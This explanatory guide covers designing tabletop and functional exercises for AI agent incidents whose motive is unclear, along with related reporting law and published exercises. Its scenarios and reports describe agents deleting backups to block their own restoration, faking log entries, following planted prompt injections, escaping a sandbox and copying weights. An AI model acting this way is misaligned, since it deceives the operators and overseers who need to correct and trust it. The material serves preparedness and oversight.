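# Designing AI incident exercises in which the AI's intent is unclear

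## How incident exercises work and what an AI agent leaves behind

An AI incident exercise is a rehearsal of an emergency that an AI system has caused or helped to cause. Staff gather, hear a hypothetical scenario, and work out how they would respond, much as they do when rehearsing for fires, floods and ransomware attacks. The cause is seldom in doubt for long in those rehearsals, but with an AI system it can remain unclear after everyone has read the logs, and the right response may depend on the cause.

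Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its cloud storage and tells it to cut the monthly bill. Overnight the agent deletes the company's backups, which does lower the bill. The next morning, an engineer argues that the agent mistook the backups for leftover copies. The head of security doubts it was a mistake, because the agent switched off deletion protection first. A third person wonders who else had the agent's password. Nobody can tell whether the agent made a mistake or meant harm, and they have to decide within the hour whether to shut it off everywhere else it works. They have at least five explanations to weigh: a setup error, a misread task, reckless pursuit of the task, deception for a goal of the agent's own, and hijacking by an outsider.

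### Tabletop, functional and red-team exercises

Most of the vocabulary for incident exercises comes from two US documents. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) is government doctrine for exercises of every kind. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a narrower version for computer systems.

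In a tabletop exercise, people sit in a room and talk through an incident without touching any real systems. A facilitator presents the scenario, asks the participants what they would do and tells them what happens next. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2023), tells planners to let participants reach their decisions without time pressure. That suits a group looking for holes in its plan, but it works less well for a group that wants to practice deciding on incomplete evidence, because time pressure is a large part of what makes such decisions hard.

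In a functional exercise, people do their jobs in a simulated environment, in real or nearly real time, instead of describing what they would do. In a tabletop version of the storage case, the engineer says she would check the deletion log, and the facilitator reads out its contents. In a functional version, she opens a copy of the log, which may run to thousands of lines, and she may miss the relevant one. HSEEP also describes a full-scale exercise, in which several organizations move real people and equipment.

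In a live red-team exercise, skilled testers attack an organization's live systems. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) describes its version as controlled tests of critical live systems, based on intelligence about real threats. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) sets out the procedure for financial firms. According to DORA TLPT, an unofficial guide to the EU rules, the attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks and the defenders do not know about it. The exercise is a demanding test of whether anyone would notice an intruder, but a poor rehearsal of the storage case, because the testers really are trying to break in and a defender who assumes hostile intent is always right.

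Tabletop exercises can also assume an adversary. The slide template that CISA (2020) offers for briefing participants begins its list of assumptions with a fictional "adversary". A designer who wants to leave the agent's motive open has to remove that word so that the briefing doesn't settle the motive before play starts.

### The parts of a scenario

Planning starts with objectives, which under HSEEP should be specific, measurable and tied to a time. Its example is that city staff must issue a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill. For the storage case, an objective might be that within half an hour of the first alert, the incident lead has stopped any further deletion and written down at least two explanations for what the agent did. An evaluator could not observe whether participants had met an objective like "Improve awareness of AI risk".

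The designers then write a scenario that outlines the simulated events and a document that HSEEP calls ground truth, which records the details that must stay the same throughout. HSEEP lists this document for distribution to all participants, and its glossary counts players as participants. In this kind of exercise, names, dates and system details can go to everyone, but the hidden truth, meaning the explanation that the designers fixed in advance, has to stay with the staff. The people who plan the exercise also cannot play in it, because someone who knows why the agent acted as it did can no longer weigh the explanations. HSEEP permits the double role when an organization is short of people, provided they are careful about what they divulge, but discretion does not solve this problem.

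Participants receive information through injects, such as an alert, a log extract or a phone call, each delivered at a set time. One sample inject from Grance and colleagues is a message that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. In functional and full-scale exercises, the staff work from a timed list of injects called the Master Scenario Events List. Each entry records the time, sender, recipient, channel, message, the response the designers expect and the objective it serves. Staff in a simulation cell speak for absent organizations, such as the cloud provider or a regulator. When participants don't do what the designers expected, the staff can release a contingency inject to prompt them. The staff need to be careful with these prompts when the AI's motive is an open question, because a facilitator who suddenly asks whether anyone has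 read the agent's instructions reveals to the whole room where the answer lies.

Evaluators and observers are also in the room but take no part in the decisions. The evaluators take notes against criteria that the planners wrote beforehand. Immediately after play, the participants hold a debrief to discuss what went well and what the plan lacked. In an exercise of this kind, the facilitator may also reveal the hidden truth. "Debrief" is used here in the NIST sense; HSEEP calls this meeting a "hotwash" and reserves "debrief" for a meeting of the staff. An after-action report then records the observations and lists corrections. Under HSEEP, each correction should have an owner and a deadline.

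### Time and money

CISA allows four hours for a tabletop and starts planning at least three months ahead. Grance and colleagues suggest two to eight hours, with shorter sessions for senior staff, and suggest starting to plan a simple tabletop one month ahead. Their functional exercises last from several hours to several days. The US government's first tabletop with the private sector on AI security incidents, in June 2024, lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). That amounts to over 200 hours of specialists' time, excluding preparation.

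Prices are harder to establish. Hays and White (2024), in *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, cite $30,000 to $50,000 as typical for a tabletop with an outside security firm. A contractor's undated price list in the records of the City of Santa Ana, California, gives almost the same range, $25,000 to $50,000. Another undated list in those records shows $75,000 for a functional exercise and $150,000 for a full-scale one, though these may be only one end of a range. Actual contract prices can be quite different. A bidder's reference in the same records describes a $375,522 contract for 2024–25 to design and develop a series with eight full-scale exercises, or about $47,000 each. For a live red-team test under the EU rules, *The CISO's guide to Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, published by the vendor Securify, estimates nine months and €100,000 to €150,000.

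None of these figures is for an exercise about an AI agent's motive. Such an exercise would probably cost more to write, because the logs have to convince an engineer who reads them closely. For frequent practice, Hays and White propose a cheaper format in which a language model runs short sessions for a small team or even one person. That could work for this subject if the agent's true motive, hidden from participants, and the records the model answers from were both fixed in advance. A model that improvised its answers might well contradict itself about the motive the participants are trying to work out.

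### What an AI agent is and what records it leaves

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program sends the model instructions and checks its output for requests to do something, such as list files or delete a folder. Each request is called a tool call. The program carries it out and sends the result back to the model as more text. This loop repeats, sometimes thousands of times, until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or something stops it.

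The agent's scope is the set of systems and actions that the organization has authorized for it. Its technical access may be much wider. In the storage case, the agent's password may have given it access to the backups without anyone having decided that it should work with them.

A responder is anyone who has to interpret the incident and decide what to do, from the engineer on call to a government minister. Responders will have some or all of the following records.

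| Record | Who writes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer, the company's engineers and the user who sets the task | The wording people remember may differ from the text that reached the model. Files and web pages that the agent read along the way can contain instructions as well. |
| Tool-call log | The model writes each request; the surrounding program records it, usually with the result | A request to run a script may look harmless while the script does a great deal more. The log misses anything that happened outside the program. |
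| Chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts | The model | It may not reflect what drove the action. Responders may have only a shortened version. |
| Summaries and change notes | The model, for human readers | They can leave out steps, report an attempt as a success, or supply a reason after the fact. |
| Network logs | Routers, firewalls and the cloud provider's systems | They show which machines connected, when, and how much data moved, but seldom the content and never the purpose. An intruder with the agent's password can look just like the agent. |

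The middle column matters most to a beginner. Three of these records contain the model's own words, so when the chain of thought and the closing summary agree, a responder has heard from one source twice. Agreement between the summary and a network log is worth more, because the model normally has no hand in writing the network log. (Whether this particular agent had permission to edit logs is worth an early phone call.)

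Even a complete set of records may leave the agent's motive unclear. In the storage case, the tool-call log could show that the agent switched off deletion protection at 2:10 and deleted the backups at 2:14. The chain of thought for those minutes might read "these are duplicates, safe to remove". An agent that had made an honest mistake would write that. An agent might also write it if it had seen signs to the contrary but settled on the reading that let it finish the job, or if it expected people to check its reasoning.

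### What counts as genuine ambiguity

Ambiguity is genuine when competent, informed people still take two or more of the rival explanations seriously, given the evidence released so far. They know what happened but disagree, or are unsure, about why. Designers can easily produce something that feels similar to participants but teaches them very little.

If a scenario is vague, participants can end up arguing about different events. When they hear only that "the AI deleted important data", one may picture the customer database and another a test folder. Grance and colleagues still recommend short scenarios, because participants often spend their time dissecting long, detailed ones. A few exact details are enough, such as which backups were deleted, at what time and under whose account. The rest can stay in the records until someone asks. An easy check is to have everyone write down privately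 what the agent did and why. The answers about what it did should match.

Another way to create false ambiguity is to hold back a fact that participants could learn with one phone call. Hays and White describe the usual convention at a tabletop: a participant names an action, such as searching the firewall logs for the last two days, and the facilitator reveals what that search would have found. Suppose the agent's intent is unclear only because participants don't know whether the backups were within its scope, and the storage manager knows. The exercise ends as soon as someone thinks of phoning the storage manager. A group that never thinks of it learns to ask more questions, which is a useful lesson, but gets no practice in judging motive. Designers therefore need to list the calls a sensible person would make, write an answer to each, and check that the agent's intent is still unclear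 afterward. The ambiguity is genuine, however, if the decisive record sits with a supplier who needs two days to release it and the decision must be made tonight.

The worst way to imitate an unclear incident is to trick participants by having every clue point to a mistake and then revealing in the debrief a plot that nothing in the evidence suggested. Those who weighed the evidence well look foolish and learn that evidence is not worth weighing. CISA's slide template promises participants that there are no "hidden agendas" or "trick questions", and an exercise with a hidden truth can keep that promise if the facilitator is truthful about what the records contain, even when the records themselves are wrong. The agent's summary may be false, because real summaries can be, but a facilitator who reports that the log has no entries after 2:14 must be telling the truth about the log. The same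 slide also promises that all players receive information at the same time. That line should probably be removed, since in a real incident the engineer and the lawyer see different things at different hours. Before play begins, participants should hear about this change, that the cause is open, and that the records have the faults real records have. If someone then asks the facilitator outright whether the agent is malicious, the fair reply is to ask which record they would like to see.

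## Five explanations for a harmful action and the decisions that depend on them

Everyone in the storage case agrees that the agent deleted the backups, but they disagree about why. To assign a probability to each explanation, they need explanations that don't overlap. Real incidents often have several causes. For example, an engineer might hand out a password that grants too much access, and an agent might then use it recklessly. Each definition below therefore concerns the main cause. Designers who write down the hidden truth should record the main cause and list the contributing conditions separately.

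### The five explanations

In a *setup error*, people gave the agent the wrong instructions, facts or access, and it did what a careful contractor would have done. For example, a configuration file lists the backup folder as safe to delete, and the agent deletes it. An instruction to "delete duplicates" is a harder case, because backups are literally duplicates. If the agent deletes them, this is a setup error if most careful contractors would have done the same, but the agent misread its task if most would have known that backups are supposed to be duplicates.

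In a *misread task*, the instructions and access were good enough, but the agent acted on a wrong interpretation and had met nothing that contradicted it. Told to cut the bill, it takes the backups for leftover copies and deletes them. Now suppose the folder held a note that the company needs these files for recovery. An agent that never opened the note still misread its task, while one that opened it and deleted the files anyway was reckless. (An agent might also have opened the note along with four thousand other files and produced no text about it afterward. Competent people can disagree about that one, which makes it useful to a designer.)

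In *reckless task pursuit*, the agent pursues its assigned task and disregards signs that its actions do harm or exceed its permission. It reads the note, writes that the note is probably out of date, and deletes the backups. That remark shows biased reasoning, which the UK AI Security Institute calls motivated reasoning. The agent interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. A reckless agent can also lie. If it fakes a log entry so that an automatic check passes and the cleanup can finish, the explanation is still reckless task pursuit, because its goal was to complete the task.

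*Deception for a goal of its own* requires both a false impression and a purpose other than the task. For example, engineers plan to restore an earlier version of the agent from backups, and the agent deletes the backups to prevent the restoration and reports a routine cleanup. The case is harder to classify if an outsider secretly trained the model to delete backups. The purpose looks like the model's own in the logs, but this is a hijack because it came from the outsider.

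In an *outside hijack*, someone with no authority over the agent directs the action by planting instructions in material the agent reads, stealing its password, or tampering with the model. For example, a web page about storage prices might contain hidden instructions to delete all backups. If the agent read the same instructions in a colleague's forgotten cleanup notes, the explanation would be a setup error.

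### What "intent" means for an AI system

For the purposes of an exercise, the intent behind an action is a pattern in what the agent would do if the facts or its instructions changed. People normally use "intent" for something in a mind, but this definition doesn't require settling whether an AI model has one. For example, to claim that the agent deleted the backups to cut the bill is to claim that it would have kept them if storage had been free. That kind of claim can be true of a chess program, and evidence can count against it.

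"Would" has to mean "usually would", because the same model can act differently on different runs when given the same text. The five explanations then lead to different predictions about the storage case.

| Explanation | A change that would probably have prevented the deletion | A change that would probably have made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Setup error | Correcting the file that lists the backups as safe to delete | Using a more careful agent |
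| Misread task | Showing the agent a plain note that the company needs the backups | Telling the agent that nobody will check its work |
| Reckless task pursuit | Making the backups free to store, so that deleting them saves nothing | Showing the agent a plain note that the company needs the backups |
| Deception for a goal of its own | Dropping the plan to restore the earlier version | Making the backups free to store |
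| Outside hijack | Removing the planted text or replacing the stolen password | Rewording the company's own instructions |

Investigators can later try some of these changes on a copy of the agent, but during the incident responders usually have only the records of one run.

### Which decisions depend on intent

Some decisions are right under all five explanations, so responders can make them before anyone has a theory of the cause. They should cut the agent's access, which works whether the agent is confused, the agent is deceptive, or an intruder is using its password. They should preserve the logs before anyone restarts the agent, because a restart may erase its working memory. They should also warn anyone the incident may have harmed, since a customer whose data is gone needs to know immediately, whatever the cause.

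Other decisions, such as whether to withdraw the model everywhere or retrain it, can't be made well without some view of intent. Withdrawal accomplishes almost nothing after a setup error, because the wrong file is in one place, whereas a disposition to deceive is present wherever the model runs. Retraining might help with recklessness, but it is wasted effort if the cause was a stolen password.

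Responders also have to decide whether to trust the agent's answers. The agent may be the quickest source on what it deleted and how to recover it. If the cause was an honest misreading, its help could save hours. If it was deceptive, or if planted text is still in its instructions, its help could make things worse. Finally, the organization has to decide whether to report the event to a regulator as deception, and what to tell the public.

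### How probable deception must be before responders act

Nobody can be certain of the explanation that night, so responders need a rule for acting on a probability. Let p be the probability that the model is deceptive. Let C_false be the loss from withdrawing a harmless model, and C_miss the loss from leaving a deceptive one in service, each compared with having made the right decision.

If responders withdraw the model, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If they keep it, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Withdrawal is cheaper when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

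p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose an organization assigns a loss of 2 to withdrawing a model that isn't deceptive and a loss of 18 to keeping one that is, in whatever unit it likes. The threshold for withdrawal is then a probability of deception of 2 / (2 + 18), or 0.10. At that probability, both options have an expected loss of 1.8. At a probability of 0.30, withdrawing the model has an expected loss of 1.4 and keeping it has an expected loss of 5.4.

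So a team can believe that the model is probably innocent and still be right to withdraw it. Evaluators should therefore record what participants believed separately from what they did. Participants can also use the rule to see which disagreements affect the decision. An engineer who puts the probability of deception at 0.15 and a security chief who puts it at 0.60 both favor withdrawal at these levels of harm, so they can stop arguing about the logs for now. If the model schedules operating rooms and the harm from a wrongful withdrawal is 9 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 0.33. Only the security chief then favors withdrawal, so they need to return to their disagreement.

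Each decision has its own probability threshold. Suppose the company rates the harm of publicly accusing a model of deception when there was none at 9, and the harm of leaving a real deception out of the first announcement at 3. It should then make the accusation only if the probability of deception is above 0.75. If the probability is 0.30, the company should withdraw the model and tell the public that it doesn't yet know the cause.

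The estimates of how harmful each mistake would be are guesses, and the rule compares only two options. Responders can often do something in between, such as letting the model continue with a person approving each action. They can also wait for another record, but that makes sense only if the record could move the estimate across the threshold and the delay would do less harm than the mistake it might prevent. A company that would also withdraw a model for recklessness has to include the probability of recklessness and separately estimate the harm of missing it.

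### Should responders ignore intent?

A security manager could reasonably object that responders should judge an incident by its harm and treat equal harms alike. The backups are gone whatever the agent intended. Its motive may never be known, and other systems stay exposed while responders debate it.

The objection is mostly right for the first hour, when containment shouldn't wait for an explanation. But the decision to withdraw a model depends on what it will do next, and the same damage can have causes that lead to very different behavior later. A policy that ignores intent also has to respond the same way to every incident that does equal harm. Suppose 100 incidents did equal harm and five of them involved a deceptive model. With the figures above, withdrawing the model every time gives a total loss of 190, because 95 of the withdrawals are needless. Never withdrawing it gives a loss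 of 90. If responders instead withdraw the model only in 20 suspicious incidents, and catch four of the five deceptive models, the loss is 50, with 32 from the 16 needless withdrawals and 18 from the deceptive model they missed.

Those numbers are invented, and the result depends on the responders being good at telling the explanations apart. If they picked their 20 incidents at random, they would catch one deceptive model on average and have a total loss of 110, which is worse than never withdrawing anything. The objection therefore holds in any organization whose responders do no better than chance, which is a reason to measure their judgment before relying on it.

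### US guidance on rogue agents

The main federal guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, is fairly close to the security manager's position. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published it in October 2026. It is voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say it may also suit companies that deploy such agents. It sets out ten practices in five stages.

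- Prepare: build technical controls, and get the organization and its staff ready to respond.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitors themselves.
- Respond: collect, keep and analyze evidence, and shut down the undesired activity.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.
- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

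The second practice includes drills, simulations and a scoring system for severity, although the agencies list severity scores among the areas that still need work.

The central term is a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The definition covers misreading, recklessness and deception without distinguishing among them. A hijack does not count as a control incident's primary cause, and a footnote treats a deliberately tampered model the same way. Setup errors can fall on either side. The deletion was instructed if the agent's instructions ordered it, but it can be a control incident if the agent exploited a misconfiguration that a person introduced, which is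 among the agencies' examples.

A responder can therefore classify the event without deciding whether the agent lied, as long as someone has checked for an intruder. Motive becomes relevant again later. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes practices that include analyzing root causes and strengthening controls before the system resumes operation. Choosing the right controls seems to require a view on why the agent acted as it did.

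Other guidance starts from an attack. The Coalition for Secure AI, or CoSAI, is an industry group, and CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) came out of its work on preparing defenders for new cybersecurity threats. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025), which introduces the framework, describes a range of systems from assistants to agents that need no human supervision, and warns that traditional response playbooks were not built for them. A designer could use the framework for the hijack explanation but would have to write much of the material for the other four. General federal guidance is also behind. In NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May workshop with more than 400 participants, updating the agency's standard incident response guidelines is still on the list of future work. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's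 current term for AI.)

### When California requires a report

Intent matters much more under California law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

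Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

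Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt, and it applies only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. One way such an incident could occur is by a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

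The storage company would probably have nothing to report even if its agent had lied, because the reporting duty falls on the model's developer, the lie was aimed at a customer, and one company's lost backups are far less serious than a catastrophe. But suppose an agent working inside the developer's company disables a monitor and nobody is hurt. If the agent misread its task, the developer doesn't have to report the event to the state. If it deceived the developer to get past the monitor, and the event shows the required increase in risk, the developer must report it within 15 days.

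The deception clause doesn't depend on whose goal the deception served. An agent that fakes a log to finish its assigned task can satisfy the clause, even if the explanation for its action is reckless task pursuit. So participants who conclude that the agent had no goal of its own still have to consider whether it deceived anyone.

Responders also have to work out when the reporting period begins. The law's definitions section doesn't define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control", or establish how sure a developer must be before it has "discovered" an incident. A team that gives deception a probability of 0.30 might withdraw the model the same night but argue for a week about whether it has discovered an incident. The law makes early reporting somewhat easier by letting a developer file an amended report if it learns more. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about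 catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Saying "we don't yet know why it did this" is therefore much safer than saying "it was a bug".

The law's one prominent test so far shows how narrowly it can apply. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal hacking test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a state official told a hearing on August 10 that the event "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, an outside investigation presented evidence that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the law's failure to apply partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. But the exclusion in the deception clause covers only evaluations designed to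 elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking skill. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk might still have ruled out a report. KQED's summary of the law omits the deception clause, so an exercise should supply the statute's own wording.

Designers can turn the state's reporting requirements into an inject. A report has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. To fill in the reasons, a team has to state its evidence for deception. Victims could also file reports, because the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page accepts them from the public as well as from developers. The team's lawyer may reasonably resist putting anything in writing because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to the people trying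 to prevent the next incident.

These rules may change soon. In September, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that the governor had told state agencies to write AI safety regulations. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists how to triage incident information among the design choices California faces in carrying out SB 53.

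### Reporting under the EU AI Act

European rules for reporting AI incidents depend mostly on harm. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers adds deadlines for a first report, which apply whatever the model's motive: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

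OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The brief adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation, so a developer may be the only party that examines why its model acted as it did. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, mandatory reports of near misses and rules on which data developers must keep.

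The weakness of rules based on harm is that they can apply too late. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, which compares the EU and California rules, warns that some incidents could escape detection for too long. If a duty to report begins only with confirmed harm, a developer may know that a model's weights have been copied out of its systems and still have nothing to report until someone uses them to cause harm.

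The EU code and California's rules can impose different reporting duties for the same incident. Suppose an agent copies its own model's weights to an outside server and nobody is hurt. The EU code counts this as a cybersecurity breach, so a developer that has signed the code has five days to report it, whatever the agent was trying to do. In California, the clauses on weights and on loss of control both require death or injury, so the duty to report depends on the deception clause. The developer's lawyers will therefore ask the engineers how likely it is that the agent deceived them.

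## How existing AI exercises portray misbehavior

Engineers who had taken part in the published AI exercises would have had little practice at answering the lawyers. Participants in these exercises face plenty of uncertainty, but most of it is about who is behind an attack or how serious it is. They seldom have to work out why an AI did something harmful. In many of the scenarios people use the AI to cause harm, and in others the AI is openly out of control. (Companies and governments also run exercises that they never publish, and those may be different.)

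### Robot Insurgency

RAND, a US research organization, runs two-hour tabletop exercises about crises involving advanced AI. Girven, one of the organizers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year. Of the nine, Robot Insurgency comes closest to an incident with an unclear motive. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

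Participants play the senior officials on the US National Security Council who advise the president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants across four groups, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had only one official among its twelve members, while all eleven members of the fourth were officials.

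In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The participants have to advise the president without being told who is responsible.

All four groups discussed the likely culprit at length because the best response to one suspect would interfere with the best response to another. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States would find it hard to mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.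 Participants also leaned toward more aggressive action when they were unsure whether more attacks were coming.

Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible. Participants would strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that an attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. These are the national equivalent of cutting the agent's access in the storage case.

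The second turn takes place a week later. Participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. The agents have no known motive and don't communicate. Every group looked for ways to attack them, from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

So participants in the second turn really don't know why the AI acted. But they have almost nothing to reason from. In the storage case, the engineer and the head of security can each point to a log entry that supports their view. Participants in Robot Insurgency get a briefing and can question an expert, but Smith and colleagues describe no record of what anyone had asked the agents to do. The participants can speculate about motive without getting any better at weighing evidence. (A designer who reuses the scenario should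 also drop its name, which gives away the second turn.)

Participants still said they needed to understand a rogue agent's motivations to communicate with it. They were also interested in a way to tell whether an AI agent's attack was accidental or intentional, because the answer would affect their response. This is some of the best published evidence that officials would find an exercise about intent useful. It isn't very strong, because RAND's notetakers recorded needs that the discussion implied as well as those that participants stated. The report also doesn't score anyone's judgment, so it can't show how well the officials told the suspects apart.

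### Criminals and rival governments

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes three tabletops with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, jointly developed the exercises. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government has publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears with equal abilities and few safeguards. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the government loses the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer.

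Criminals direct the attacks in this scenario, so participants had no AI motive to discover, but they were unsure how severe the attacks were. They had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they lost time arguing about what kind of event they faced. They also had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and had to rely on its developer, whose account might have been biased.

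Both problems would probably be worse if the AI's intent were unclear. Officials who lose time debating how serious an incident is could easily lose more debating what caused it, so they should decide beforehand how likely deception must be before they withdraw a model. A government that relies on a developer to describe a model's risks would also rely on that developer for the logs relevant to the model's intent.

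RAND's other published scenarios involve different uncertainties. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated how much AI adds to biological threats and whether to restrict the models or go after the people misusing them. The AI is a tool, and the accident is in the handling of the virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI within a year, and then a US company claims to have it already. Participants have to judge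 whether such claims are credible, which is a question about what the AI can do.

Military scenarios tend to name the enemy at the start. DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes a half-day exercise for executives from companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, in which an adversary uses AI to launch continuous, adapting attacks on US Army networks. DiMolfetta's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes members of Congress responding to simulated Chinese attacks on US infrastructure. In both, participants know who is attacking and why, so they can spend all their time on the response.

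In Intelligence Rising, a game about governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI, the deception is between the people playing those governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 43 games between 2020 and 2024, reports that players in charge of companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally.

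### Possible loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation at a Washington symposium for people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. Participants played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments such as China's. They began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. Later they received signs of foreign interference and learned that China might have developed AGI.

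The participants therefore had to work out whether an incident had happened, and then whether a foreign government was involved. The institute lists verification, containment and proportionate response among the questions they struggled with, and doesn't mention the AI's motive. It concluded that current crisis responses may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. One participant said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. These are impressions from a single workshop, though the RAND groups also complained that they had no plan.

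Starting an exercise with ambiguous intelligence is probably realistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) predicts that a real loss of control would come gradually at first, without "blinking red lights". The first sign might then look much like the storage case, in which an agent does something outside its scope and several innocent explanations are available.

The US government's exercises with industry are mainly about cooperation. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the aims of two of them, including the one in June 2024. The agency wanted to see how companies and governments would share information, what procedures companies follow in a multistage AI incident, and where their plans needed work. None of the stated objectives is to determine why an AI system acted as it did. CISA used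 the lessons to write a playbook for collaborating on AI security incidents, and tested a draft in the second exercise with AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. Such a playbook can help a company find the right contact at another company, but staff there still have to interpret the logs.

### Accountability and public reaction

Small organizations can use the National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government kit with three one-hour scenarios for groups of three to five. In the scenarios, a chatbot gives customers misleading information, a recruitment tool appears to treat applicants unfairly, and a grant application drafted with AI contains inaccurate citations. Participants need no technical knowledge. Each group records its own gaps and agrees on up to three actions, so the kit has no findings of its own.

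The centre tells facilitators to steer discussion away from how the AI works and back to who is accountable. In the grant scenario, it also warns them that participants may dwell on "intent or blame", presumably meaning the intent of the staff who prepared the application. Steering discussion away from how the AI works is sensible for a small business whose chatbot has probably made an ordinary mistake, but it would ruin an exercise about an agent's motive, because how the agent works is part of the evidence.

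However, the centre's technique of questioning vague answers is worth borrowing. If a participant says "We would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. A participant in the storage case who says "We would check the logs" should have to say which log, who can open it and how long that would take.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately planning for the backlash after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. According to Curi, the planning includes testing worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI responded that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't regard them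 as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi doesn't describe any scenario in which staff must work out why a model acted as it did, but OpenAI's scenarios could include one.

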